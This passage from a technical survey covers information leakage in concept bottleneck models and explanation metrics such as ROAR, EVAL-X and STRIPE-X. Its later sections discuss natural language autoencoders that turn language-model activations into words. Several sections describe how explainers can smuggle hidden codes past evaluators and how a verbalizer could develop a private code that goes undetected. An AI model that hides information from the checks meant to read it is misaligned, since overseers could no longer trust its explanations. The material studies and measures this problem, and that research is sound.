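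The annotations offer a simpler explanation. Koh and colleagues cleaned up the bird data by majority vote, so if most crows have black wings, every crow counts as having black wings. The part of a model that predicts concepts can then do well by recognising the species and giving its usual attributes. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) found that models could score a bird part without needing to see it. In *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024), chest x-ray models used clearly different regions for different concepts when the annotations described each image, but much the same region for all concepts when every image in a class shared the same annotations. Even with annotations for each image, the models predicted some concepts using areas outside those that experts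 had marked.

Such a model may predict wing colour from species, although its explanation presents wing colour as the reason for the species. Automatic annotation can have the same effect. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) tested VLG-CBM, a system that assigns concepts to particular classes before annotating the images, by replacing every concept name with a random phrase such as "bird pizza". The system could still identify birds correctly from one or two of these concepts, because the assignment revealed the class.

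### Correcting a concept

Concept bottleneck models let a person overrule a score. If a radiologist sees no bone spur where the model has scored one, she can set the score to 0 and the label part will predict again. This also tests for leakage, because the correction erases any other information the score carried. In the cat and dog example, a dog scores 0.83 for fur and 0.97 for tail. Setting fur to its true value of 1 makes fur the higher score, which changes the prediction from "dog", the right answer, to "cat".

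Koh and colleagues found that correcting two concepts on the knee x-rays reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. But when they set $\lambda$ to 0.01, so that the concepts hardly counted in joint training, replacing the concept scores with the true values slightly increased the error. Havasi and colleagues found that independently trained models improved as more concepts were corrected, while sequentially and jointly trained models soon lost accuracy and still made mistakes when every concept was correct.

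A failed correction doesn't prove leakage, though. If the part of the model that predicts the label was trained only on predicted scores, it may never have received an exact 1, and it can react badly to unfamiliar input even if the old score carried no extra information. On the bird data, Koh and colleagues' joint model used unbounded scores, so they had to choose a number to stand for "yes". When they retrained it with scores between 0 and 1, corrections worked better, but the error rate before any correction rose by 2.5 percentage points.

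### Forcing scores to 0 or 1

*Soft* concepts are the ordinary fractional scores. With *hard* concepts, the model turns each predicted score into a yes or no before passing it to the part that predicts the label, which is trained on true zeros and ones. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) confirmed that this works in a test where the concepts were useless by design. Accuracy stayed high with soft concepts but fell to about 50% with hard ones, the level expected from useless concepts.

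Havasi and colleagues measured the trade-off on the bird dataset and on hospital records, where the task was to predict a patient's early warning score from 22 concepts such as "severe fever".

| Model | Birds: all 112 concepts right | Birds: species right | Hospital: score right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% | 48.0% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% | 47.9% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% | 46.6% |
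| Hard, concepts predicted in sequence | 81.4% | 81.7% | 48.5% |

Models with hard concepts scored about three percentage points lower than those with soft concepts on the birds, and one and a half points lower on the hospital records. The true difference on the birds may be larger, because the hard models had a more powerful label part. The model in the second row identified the species in 82.1% of photographs but almost never got all 112 concepts right. A few concept errors needn't affect the species prediction, so this result doesn't prove leakage by itself, but the same kind of model also failed the correction test.

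The last row shows that part of the accuracy loss had nothing to do with leakage. A standard concept part predicts each concept separately. If it gives fur and scales a 50% chance each, separate draws will produce an animal with both a quarter of the time and an animal with neither a quarter of the time. Havasi and colleagues instead predicted the concepts one after another, with each prediction taking the earlier ones into account. This recovered most of the lost accuracy on the birds and all of it on the hospital records, where training took about six times as long per pass through the data.

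Both of these concept lists were long enough for their tasks. For shorter lists, Havasi and colleagues added a *side channel*, extra unnamed yes-or-no values that the model learns for itself. With the side channel, hard models matched the accuracy of soft ones, and corrections still worked. A user can switch the side channel off to get a prediction that uses only the named concepts. Comparing the two predictions gives an estimate of how much relevant information the list is missing.

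### Measuring and penalising leakage

Most measures of leakage compare predicted scores with true concepts. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as any accuracy above the best that the true concepts allow. By that definition, the model with the missing third concept leaked at least 15 percentage points. The measure can miss leakage in a model whose other errors keep it below the ceiling. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) uses the information about the label that the scores $\hat c$ add once the hard concepts $c$ are known:

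$$I(y;\hat c\mid c)=H(y\mid c)-H(y\mid \hat c,c)$$

Here $H$ is the remaining uncertainty about the label. For the cats and dogs, it falls from one bit to zero.

Two other scores measure leakage concept by concept. One measures how much more a predicted concept reveals about the label than its true value does, and the other how much more two predicted concepts reveal about each other than their true values do. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied both to four types of model, each trained once. On the first measure, a plain concept bottleneck scored 0.052 and a probabilistic variant 0.108. A model called ECBM had the best score, 0.002, but only because it predicts the label from the image and bypasses its concepts, which explained its predictions less than the other models' concepts explained theirs. According to *Certified, Not Explained* (2026), an older score, OIS, largely reflects how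 weakly a model's features predict their own concepts, and it ranked two models in the wrong order in one comparison.

Researchers have also built penalties for leakage into training. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) adds a component that tries to predict each concept's internal representation from the true concept alone. It would predict the coded fur score poorly, because "has fur" is equally true of cats and dogs, yet one gets 0.97 and the other 0.83. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) combines a leakage penalty with a different type of label part. Adding both to independently trained models reduced measured leakage by 74% in one comparison and 46% in another, and lowered task accuracy by about 2%.

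### When the list of concepts is too short

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. Concept lists are usually incomplete because annotation is expensive and nobody knows in advance which concepts a task will need. If a model needs the concept "scales" to tell reptiles from other animals and the list omits it, the model must get that information from somewhere else or do badly.

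The main experiment gave models only 22 of the bird concepts. An independently trained model identified 47.6% of birds correctly. A hybrid model, which added 500 unnamed numbers to the 22 named scores, identified 73.3% and predicted the named concepts about as well as the independent model. Corrections have almost no effect on such hybrids after ordinary joint training, so Espinosa Zarlenga made them effective by adding a second loss, which measures the label error when every named concept has its true value.

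The hybrid also seemed to use the named concepts sensibly. On average, 4.3 of its five most heavily weighted inputs for a species were also in the independent model's top five. Two independent models trained from different random starts shared 4.5, and a hybrid without the extra loss shared only 2.0. This comparison covers only the largest weights, and hundreds of smaller ones can together matter a great deal. After several corrections, the hybrid was more accurate than the independent model was with all 22 concepts correct, so it must have been using information that none of the names cover. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the hybrid's explanations are partial, but points out that a model without leakage can't fully explain the label from a short list either.

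That is a good argument for an openly unnamed channel, where users can at least see that the prediction doesn't rest only on the listed concepts, but a weaker one for information hidden inside a score called "fur". *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) makes a similar distinction: it accepts extra information about the label when the concepts are insufficient and the leakage is well controlled, but treats it as always undesirable for one concept to carry information about another.

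Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage *benign* if the extra information makes up for what the concepts lack and each concept's own information stays in the part of the model that a correction changes. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026), Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, prove that a correction can increase a model's error by any amount even if the model meets the second condition exactly and the first as closely as one likes. This can happen because the correction changes the named concept's score but leaves the unnamed numbers as they were, and the part of the model that predicts the label may never have learned to handle that combination.

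People also rarely correct every concept. Verghese and colleagues trained hybrids on 80 different lists of 50 bird concepts and corrected the concepts one by one in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's loss, correcting all 50 helped on average, but in 91.2% of the orders the model at some point did worse than with no corrections. Adding a penalty for any single correction that increases the label error reduced that share to 51.4% and left accuracy at about 78%. The harm was small on average even before the new penalty, which cut the average worst case by 93%. The harm was greater when the list left out more of what the task needed.

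## Whether the metrics can catch encoding

Developers usually compare explainers by their scores. If a score rewards encoding, choosing by it will favour explainers that encode, even among those trained without a partner. The main scores, listed in the table, differ in which part of the input a model reads and where that model comes from.

| Score | What the model reads | Which model | Good result |
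|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Everything except the selection | The original model | Confidence falls |
| Sufficiency | Only the selection | The original model | Confidence holds |
| ROAR | Everything except the selection | A new one, trained on such inputs | Accuracy is low |
| KAR | Only the selection | A new one, trained on such inputs | Accuracy is high |
| FRESH | Only the selected text | A new one, trained on such texts | Accuracy is high |
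| EVAL-X | Only the selection | A new one, trained on random masks | Accuracy or log-probability is high |

### Scores that use the original model

The first two scores come from *ERASER* (2019), a collection of text datasets in which people have marked the rationales. Let $f(\hat y\mid x)$ be a model's confidence in its predicted label $\hat y$ after reading the text $x$. Let $e$ be the selected words and $x\setminus e$ the rest. Then

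$$\text{comprehensiveness}=f(\hat y\mid x)-f(\hat y\mid x\setminus e)$$

$$\text{sufficiency}=f(\hat y\mid e)-f(\hat y\mid x)$$

The version of sufficiency used here, where higher is better, comes from *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023). *ERASER* defines sufficiency with the opposite sign. Goodhart's law is the rule that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it.

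In their example, a model is 70% confident that "I like this movie. The acting is great." is positive. It is 80% confident given only the selected words, "like acting is great", and 40% confident given the rest. Sufficiency is therefore 0.1 and comprehensiveness is 0.3.

Hsia and colleagues raised both scores without improving any explanation. They put the model in a wrapper that uses a second network to classify each input as a whole text, a selection, or the text left over after a selection is removed. For a whole text, the wrapper returns the original model's answer. For a selection, it reports 100% confidence in the label that came with it, and for leftover text it reports 0%. In the example, sufficiency rises to 0.3 and comprehensiveness to 0.7. Their sum is 1, the highest possible value, because the confidence on the whole text cancels out.

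The wrapper raised scores sharply on real data. On film reviews, with the top 10% of words chosen by attention weight, comprehensiveness rose from 0.18 to 0.89. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, it rose from 0.03 to 0.73 for the Integrated Gradients method. Averaged over four explanation methods, the sum of the two scores rose from 0.14 to 0.78 on the reviews and from 0.05 to 0.88 on BoolQ.

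One of the four methods selects words at random. With the wrapper, its summed score on film reviews was 0.77. The highest score among the other methods without the wrapper was 0.37, by LIME.

The wrapper changed almost nothing for ordinary inputs. Hsia and colleagues report that it recognised whole texts 99% of the time and that prediction quality stayed the same on film reviews and BoolQ. On two other datasets, prediction quality fell by up to 1.5 points for some methods.

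This wrapper changes the model, not the explanation, so it isn't an example of encoding. But it shows that both scores depend on how a model treats fragments of text, which its users may never give it. A model's behaviour on fragments need not match how it treats whole texts.

Sufficiency can catch some codes. If a selector uses a lone full stop to encode "positive", a classifier trained on whole reviews should not predict "positive" with confidence, because it never learned that association. But sufficiency would probably miss a code that used the word "terrible". The classifier would probably predict "negative" with confidence from that word, even if it described the reviewer's day and the selector had inferred the sentiment from other parts of the review.

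### Scores that retrain a model

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* why a model's reaction to fragments is hard to interpret. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with a constant value. The accuracy of a network trained on intact photographs fell from 76.7% to 0.5%, but a new network trained on the damaged photographs reached 63.5%. Most of the drop therefore came from the unfamiliar look of the images, not from missing information.

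Their score, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), avoids this problem. It removes the pixels that an explanation ranks highest from every training and test image, then trains a new network from scratch. The lower the new network's accuracy, the better the explanation. By this measure, three popular methods did no better than ranking pixels at random. An appendix reports the reverse test, KAR ("keep and retrain"), which keeps the highest-ranked pixels, so higher accuracy means a better explanation. KAR hardly distinguished between methods.

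Later papers have mixed these versions up. Jethani and colleagues object to ROAR because the new model can learn whatever code the selections contain, but they describe a model trained and tested on the selected inputs, which is KAR. Their objection is correct for KAR, where reading the code raises the score. Under ROAR, a new model that reads a code from the pattern of gaps becomes more accurate, which counts against the explanation.

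Puli and colleagues describe ROAR correctly but reverse FRESH. They say FRESH deletes the selected words and tests what remains, but in the original by Jain and colleagues, the final classifier is trained and tested only on the selected text. The proof that FRESH misses encoding is therefore about a score that Jain and colleagues didn't propose, although the original version also fails on the same example.

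ROAR has another weakness, which doesn't involve codes. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred the maps of pixel importance that explanation methods produce. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the model. Yet one kind of blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and another improved it in 74.

This is probably because blurred maps remove solid patches, which the network can't fill in from neighbouring pixels. On bird photographs, a retrained network was 71.0% accurate when half the pixels were removed at random, but only 28.2% accurate when one random rectangle of the same area was removed, even though neither choice of pixels depended on a model.

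Song and colleagues also construct a case in which an explanation shows which of two inputs a model uses. They replace it with a fixed explanation that always identifies the input the label depends on. The ROAR score improves, even though the new explanation contains no information about the model. ROAR can therefore give a better score to an explanation that describes the data, even when the aim is to explain the model.

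### A noisy version of the three coins

Puli and colleagues compare the scores on an example small enough to work out by hand, a noisy version of their earlier three-coin example. The inputs $a$, $b$ and $c$ are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. The input $c$ is a switch that determines whether the label depends on $a$ or $b$. If $c$ is 1, the label matches $a$ with probability 0.9, and if $c$ is 0, it matches $b$ with the same probability.

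One selector shows $a$ when $c$ is 1 and $b$ when $c$ is 0, but never shows $c$. It encodes because its choice of input reveals the value of $c$. Three others can't encode because each shows the same inputs every time. One shows all three inputs, one only $a$, and one only $c$.

EVAL-X scores a selection by the average log-probability that the label receives given the displayed values alone. With the full input, the correct probability is always 0.9 for one label and 0.1 for the other, so the score is

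$$0.9\ln 0.9+0.1\ln 0.1\approx-0.325$$

No selection can do better than this. Now suppose that the selector hides the switch and shows that $a$ is 1. EVAL-X doesn't know why the selector chose $a$. It allows for a 50% chance that the label follows $a$ and a 50% chance that it follows $b$, which gives the label 1 a probability of $0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.5=0.7$. In reality, the label matches the displayed value 90% of the time, so the score is

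$$0.9\ln 0.7+0.1\ln 0.3\approx-0.441$$

Always showing $a$ gives the same probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, but the label now matches the displayed value only 70% of the time. The score is $0.7\ln 0.7+0.3\ln 0.3$, or about −0.611. The value of $c$ alone does not help predict the label, so always showing it scores $\ln 0.5$, about −0.693.

The same calculation applies to the retraining scores if they also use log-probabilities. The last column is for STRIPE-X, a score Puli and colleagues designed to penalise encoding.

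| Selection | ROAR (lower is better) | KAR and original FRESH | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three inputs | −0.693 | −0.325 | −0.325 | −0.325 |
| $a$ or $b$, hiding the switch | −0.693 | −0.325 | −0.441 | −2.48 |
| Always $a$ | −0.509 | −0.611 | −0.611 | −0.611 |
| Always $c$ | −0.509 | −0.693 | −0.693 | −0.693 |

ROAR gives its best possible score to the selection that hides the switch. If $c$ is 1, the selector removes $a$, leaving $b$ and $c$, which then reveal nothing about the label. KAR and the original FRESH also give this selection their best score. A model trained on the selections learns that the displayed value matches the label 90% of the time, and it does not need information about whether the value came from $a$ or $b$.

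Only EVAL-X notices that something is missing, and it still ranks the encoding selection above two selections that don't encode.

### Weak and strong detection

Puli and colleagues judge a score by two standards. A score *weakly detects* encoding if the explanations with the best possible score never encode. It *strongly detects* encoding if every explanation that doesn't encode outscores every explanation that does. ROAR, KAR and FRESH fail even the weak standard in the three-coin example.

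EVAL-X meets the weak standard. The proof looks at how far an explanation falls short of the best score. Write $x_v$ for the displayed values. The shortfall is

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P(y\mid x)\,\|\,P(y\mid x_v)\big)\Big]$$

which is zero only if the displayed values give the same probabilities as the full input. In that case the rest of the input has nothing to add. The selector's choice depends only on the input, so knowing the choice adds nothing either, and the explanation doesn't encode.

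EVAL-X fails the strong standard because −0.441 is higher than −0.611. This becomes a practical problem when explanations must be short. If a selector can show only one of the three inputs, no selection reaches −0.325, and the proof about the best possible score no longer applies. The selection that hides the switch then gets the highest score available, −0.441.

REAL-X trains its selector against the same kind of predictor as EVAL-X, so a length limit should lead it to hide switches. Puli and colleagues tested this in two simulations, each with a switch and two inputs that do nothing. Limited to one input, REAL-X selected the same one as the switch-hiding rule in at least 80% of cases. They found these selections by searching for the best-scoring ones instead of training a network to make them, so poor training can't explain the result. On a set of images, REAL-X could show one of four patches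 and hid the switch in every image.

In the experiments on tables, REAL-X had almost always shown the switch. The difference is that it could show any number of columns there, with a small penalty for each. In the three-coin example, the best selection depends on the size of that penalty. Showing the switch $c$ along with the relevant input raises the score from −0.441 to −0.325, a gain of 0.116. If the penalty per input is below 0.116, the best selection includes the switch. Between 0.116 and 0.252, it shows one relevant input and hides the switch. Above 0.252, it shows nothing.

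### Raising the EVAL-X score with a code

Hsia and colleagues had already reported that simple codes could do well on EVAL-X. They used film reviews and a classifier that was right 92.5% of the time. Their first method counts how often each word occurs in positive and negative training reviews. For a new review, it selects the words in the review that are most typical of the classifier's prediction, without checking which words the classifier used.

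The second method exploits the evaluator. Anyone with access to EVAL-X can try each word of a review and select one that produces the desired prediction. For the case without access, Hsia and colleagues trained four copies of EVAL-X from different random starts and selected words by majority vote.

The table shows the accuracy of EVAL-X on these selections. Lengths are in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

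| Tokens selected | Typical words | Words chosen with copies of EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.5% | 84.0% |
| 10 | 83.7% | 80.0% |
| 50 | 91.7% | 83.0% |
| 100 | 92.4% | 91.0% |

Hsia and colleagues counted a code as caught if accuracy under EVAL-X was more than 10 points below the explainer's own accuracy. EVAL-X caught the first method at one token and at five, where its accuracy was 77.6%, but not at ten or more. The ten-token result was close to the threshold and varied by about five points between evaluators, so some of them would have caught it. EVAL-X caught the second method at ten tokens but not at one or fifty. The evidence comes from a single dataset with 200 test reviews.

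The proof that the best EVAL-X score rules out encoding doesn't apply directly to these results, because they differ from its conditions in several ways. The most important difference is length, since the selections have ten tokens and the film reviews average 728 words. A selection this short will usually get a lower score than the full review, and below that score EVAL-X can rate a selection that encodes above one that doesn't. Selecting words typical of the verdict, like showing "terrible" because the film got a bad review, is encoding by prediction. Those words do suggest the verdict, so they deserve some credit from EVAL-X.

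The proof also concerns log-probabilities, while Hsia and colleagues measured accuracy and AUROC (the chance that the evaluator ranks a random positive review above a random negative one). If the evaluator becomes less confident, accuracy doesn't change as long as its predictions stay the same, and AUROC doesn't change as long as their order does. In the three-coin example, hiding the switch lowers EVAL-X's confidence from 0.9 to 0.7, but its prediction is still right 90% of the time. Puli and colleagues confirmed this in simulations, where several encoding selections had the same accuracy and AUROC as the best explanation, so EVAL-X can fail even the weak standard with these measures.

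In the original experiments on tabular data, accuracy gave little indication of encoding. Jethani and colleagues found that L2X selected the switch in 24.3%, 31.2% and 61.5% of rows on the three datasets. Its accuracy under EVAL-X was slightly higher than under its own predictor on two datasets and 0.4 points lower on the other. INVASE, which omitted the switch in most rows, lost 1.8 to 4.5 points, so neither method would have crossed the 10-point threshold.

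Finally, the proof assumes that EVAL-X knows the exact probabilities. Puli and colleagues give an example where it doesn't. The evaluator wrongly treats one column of noise as a sure sign of the label 1, and another as a sure sign of the label 0. A selector that works out the label and shows the matching column of noise gets a perfect score. The second method of Hsia and colleagues looks for errors of this kind. Its success with copies suggests that evaluators trained on the same data share some of these errors, so keeping the evaluator secret offers limited protection.

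EVAL-X is still useful for detecting codes made of arbitrary positions, such as the single pixels L2X selects. It is much worse at detecting encoding when the selected inputs are relevant or suggestive but don't show why they were chosen.

### A score that penalises encoding

STRIPE-X (for "strongly information-penalized evaluator") starts with the EVAL-X score and subtracts a penalty for encoding:

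$$\text{STRIPE-X}=\text{EVAL-X}-\alpha\,\phi,\qquad \phi=\mathbb{E}\big[I(E_v;\,y\mid x_v)\big]$$

As in the definition of encoding, $E_v$ records whether the selector chose exactly the inputs $v$. The quantity $\phi$ measures how much information that fact adds about the label once the displayed values are known, and $\phi$ is zero if and only if the explanation doesn't encode. The weight $\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty, and Puli and colleagues set it to 20 throughout.

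For the selector that hides the switch, suppose again that $a$ is 1. Uncertainty here is measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

1. Given only the value of $a$, the label is 1 with probability 0.7. The uncertainty is 0.611 nats.
2. If the selector chose $a$, then $c$ must be 1 and the probability rises to 0.9. The uncertainty is 0.325 nats.
3. If the selector didn't choose $a$, then $c$ must be 0 and the probability is 0.5. The uncertainty is 0.693 nats.
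4. Both cases are equally likely, so the average uncertainty once the choice is known is 0.509 nats.

Knowing the selector's choice therefore reduces the uncertainty by 0.611 − 0.509, or about 0.102 nats. By symmetry, the same holds for the other values. Multiplying by 20 gives a penalty of 2.03, so the STRIPE-X score is −0.441 − 2.03, or about −2.48. Selections that always show the same inputs receive no penalty.

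The proof that a large enough weight always works rests on a dividing line at $-H(y)$, the score for guessing from the label's overall frequencies. An explanation that doesn't encode can't score below that line, because its displayed values can only help and it pays no penalty. An explanation that encodes has an EVAL-X score of at most $-H(y\mid x)$, the score for the full input. It therefore falls below the line whenever

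$$\alpha>\frac{H(y)-H(y\mid x)}{\phi}$$

In the three-coin example, the right-hand side is about 3.6, so a weight of 20 is more than enough.

This ranking can put a useless explanation above an informative one. Always showing $c$ tells a reader nothing about the label, but it ranks above a selection that always shows the relevant input and hides only the switch. A hospital that followed the ranking would prefer an explainer that showed every patient's hair colour to one that showed the right scan without the troponin result. STRIPE-X is therefore more useful for detecting encoding than as a complete measure of quality.

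### Cats, dogs and coloured patches

Puli and colleagues tested the scores on images made of four patches. The two on the left show a colour, and each of the two on the right shows a cat or a dog. The label is the top animal if the colour is blue and the bottom animal if it is red.

They compared five ways of selecting patches. The ROAR column gives the retrained network's loss, so higher is better in every column.

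| Selection | Encodes | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and relevant animal | No | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the bottom animal | No | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Upper or lower colour patch, depending on the predicted label | Yes | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |
| Patch that best suggests the predicted label | Yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| Relevant animal without the colour | Yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |

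ROAR caught only the positional code, probably because the retrained network could read the code from the missing patch's position. It scored the other two encoding selections the same as the best explanation. EVAL-X scored all three below the best explanation, but scored two of them higher than always showing the bottom animal. STRIPE-X scored all three below the dividing line at −0.69, and scored the best explanation and always showing the bottom animal above it. It also flagged REAL-X's selections on these images as encoding, along with some explanations by the language model Llama 3 in a separate test.

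### How far STRIPE-X can be trusted

The correct ranking in the last row depended on the weight. At a weight of 20, the gap between −0.41 and −0.87 implies an estimated $\phi$ of only 0.023 nats. At a weight of 10, the score would have been about −0.64, which is above the line, and the explanation would have passed. Puli and colleagues chose 20 because it separated explanations they already knew were encoding from ones they knew were not. A developer testing an unfamiliar explainer doesn't already know which explanations encode, so they can't check the weight this way.

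No single weight works for every explanation, either. The weight the proof requires grows as $\phi$ shrinks, and an explainer that rarely encodes can have a $\phi$ close to zero. With a weight of 20, an encoding explanation that scores −0.41 on EVAL-X in this test goes undetected if its $\phi$ is below about 0.014 nats. If the calculation were exact, a score below the line would prove encoding, but a score above it would not show whether the explanation encodes.

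The calculation is approximate because $\phi$ has to come from trained networks. One network receives the displayed values, sometimes with the label and sometimes without, and predicts whether the selector chose exactly those inputs. If the label improves the prediction, the explanation encodes. A network that is bad at this task will fail to detect the connection between the label and the selection, which makes the penalty too small.

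This may have happened with the cats and dogs. If every animal were easy to recognise, a dog in one patch would mean a 75% chance that the label is "dog". That chance would rise to 100% if we also knew that the selector chose that patch, and fall to 50% if we knew that it didn't. The true $\phi$ would then be about 0.22 nats, more than nine times the estimate. The patches are only 32 pixels wide, so part of the difference may come from animals that are hard to recognise.

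Overestimating $\phi$ can also cause a good explanation to be flagged, and a large weight magnifies the error. The explanation that always shows the bottom animal scores −0.61, only 0.08 above the line, so with a weight of 20, overestimating its $\phi$ by 0.004 nats would be enough to flag it. The best explanation in the table had an estimated penalty of 0.04, even though its true $\phi$ is zero.

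All of these tests applied STRIPE-X to explanations that had not been optimised for it. Puli and colleagues suggest using it as a training objective for explainers but leave that to future work, and no published study seems to have tried it since. An explainer trained this way could raise its score by giving up its code. It could also switch to a code that the network estimating $\phi$ fails to detect, much as the second method of Hsia and colleagues found words that EVAL-X misread. Testing for such a code would require training a new estimator after the explainer's training had finished.

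## Language models trained to put activations into words

An explainer that writes sentences has far more ways to pass information in code than one that picks pixels. The newest explainers of this kind describe *activations*, the long lists of numbers a language model computes at each layer for each token of text. Activations hold the information the model uses to produce its next word, but people can't read them.

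Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic call their pair of models a *natural language autoencoder*, or NLA. An autoencoder compresses its input and then rebuilds it, and in an NLA the compressed form is ordinary English. The *verbalizer* describes an activation in up to about 500 tokens, and the *reconstructor* rebuilds the activation from that description. Both start as copies of the *target*, the model under study.

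### How the training works

The target stays fixed. The researchers run text through it, record activations at one layer (about two-thirds of the way through the network in their main tests), and rescale each activation to the same length. The verbalizer's prompt asks for a description and contains a placeholder token, which the activation replaces. The reconstructor, a copy of the target without its later layers, reads the description. A small learned layer then converts the reconstructor's internal state at the last token into a rebuilt activation.

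The verbalizer starts as a copy of the target model, which has never received an activation in place of a word, so at first it produces nonsense. The researchers therefore begin with a *warm start*. They cut off passages of text at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to list the four or five features that a language model would use to predict what comes next. One passage on Korean history breaks off at "the Annals of the Jos", and Claude's list includes the unfinished name of the dynasty and the formal style of a chronicle. The verbalizer learns to write such lists from the activation at the cut-off point, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the list.

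Claude writes these lists from the text, without access to the activations. According to the paper, the prompt "deliberately leads the witness" by asking Claude to imagine what the target is processing. So the verbalizer first learns to write what Claude considers plausible, and the researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. The verbalizer also keeps the style of Claude's lists through the rest of training.

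The main training then repeats three steps:

1. The verbalizer samples several descriptions of each activation in a batch.
2. The reconstructor rebuilds the activations from the descriptions, and ordinary regression adjusts it to reduce the squared error.
3. Reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write the descriptions that led to smaller errors.

Let $h$ be an activation, $z$ a description, $V$ the verbalizer and $R$ the reconstructor. In its basic form, the verbalizer's training maximises

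$$\mathbb{E}_h\Big[\mathbb{E}_{z\sim V(\cdot\mid h)}\big[-\|h-R(z)\|^2\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(V(\cdot\mid h)\,\|\,V_0(\cdot\mid h)\big)\Big]$$

where $V_0$ is the verbalizer as it was after the warm start. The first term is the reward. The second is a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for drifting away from what the warm-started verbalizer would have written. In practice the reward uses the logarithm of the error, though informal tests suggest that the writing would be better without the logarithm.

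Reconstruction quality is the *fraction of variance explained*, or FVE:

$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-R(z)\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar h\|^2}$$

Always guessing the mean activation $\bar h$ gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. The warm start typically reaches 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs reach 0.6 to 0.8. Going from 0.35 to 0.70 cuts the error from 65% to 30% of the error from guessing the mean. An openly released NLA for the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5 has an FVE of 0.752 on the kind of text it was trained on, according to its Hugging Face model card (*nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*).

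### The same incentive as for a selector

The verbalizer corresponds to the selector in earlier designs, and the reconstructor to the predictor. The reward depends on the description only through $R(z)$, so the description only has to be text that this particular reconstructor can decode. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the reconstruction objective requires a description to be readable, or even to be related in meaning to the activation.

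Each update treats the other network as fixed, but over many updates the two adapt to each other. One of the paper's examples shows how this could go wrong. The target is partway through a comic couplet about a man who grabs a carrot, and the description quotes a line that isn't in the text: "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer." Suppose the verbalizer happened to mention jackets slightly more often for comic verse than for other text. The same feedback that can turn a corner pixel into a sign for a 7 could then strengthen that link. False wording that the reconstructor relies on in this way is a *private code*. The jacket may well be a harmless invention, but the reward would not penalise it if it were a private code.

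An explanation has plenty of room for a hidden code. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a text of 500 tokens can convey up to about 8,300 bits. Fluent English uses only a fraction of the possible token combinations, but the explainer can still vary its synonyms, examples and invented details.

True descriptions have an initial advantage over a private code, which a selector's honest choices lack. The reconstructor begins as a language model, so reading about comic verse probably puts it in a state somewhat like the one that comic verse itself produces, whereas a private code has to develop during training. The drift penalty also discourages strange text, but it pulls the verbalizer towards its warm-started version, including that version's mistakes.

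The reward also weights information by how much it changes the activation, which may not match how much it matters to a person. If the model's suspicion that it is being tested accounted for 1% of the variance, omitting it would lower FVE by at most about 0.01. A long description of the text's genre could easily raise FVE by more than that.

Chalnev independently developed a very similar method. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Chalnev's descriptions were specific enough to identify the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this mostly as confirmation that the round trip works, "not that the descriptions are good".

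### Whether the descriptions become more informative

A rise in FVE can't settle that, because a private code would raise it too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore built five prediction tasks about information an activation should contain, and had a separate model try to answer them from the descriptions. That model took no part in the NLA's training, so a private code should not have helped it.

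Scores improved during training for all three targets, Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, but some gains were small. On one classification task, the NLA for Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%, so the warm start had already supplied nearly all of the performance. A model that read the original text would probably do well on all five tasks, and the researchers use them only to compare stages of training. The NLA for Opus 4.6 did best on four of the five tasks despite having the lowest FVE throughout. The targets differ too much for a fair comparison, but FVE is a poor guide to which of two NLAs for different models is more informative.

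#### Editing a description

A stronger kind of evidence comes from changing a description and observing what the target does. At the end of the couplet's first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the NLA's description of Opus 4.6 was already full of rabbits. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese", and ran both versions through the reconstructor. The difference between the two rebuilt activations gives a direction, $\Delta$, which they added to the target's real activation $h$:

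$$h\;\rightarrow\;h+\alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}$$

With a large enough strength $\alpha$, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. This worked in roughly half of the attempts, and some of the resulting lines were odd. Replacing the activation outright with the rebuilt one had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it reliably produced "mouse" in Haiku 3.5 at a different layer.

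The reconstructor evidently used something close to the ordinary meaning of at least those edited words, because an arbitrary code word would have been unlikely to push the model towards mice. But adding a "mouse" direction might make any model more likely to write "mouse", whether or not it had planned a rhyme.

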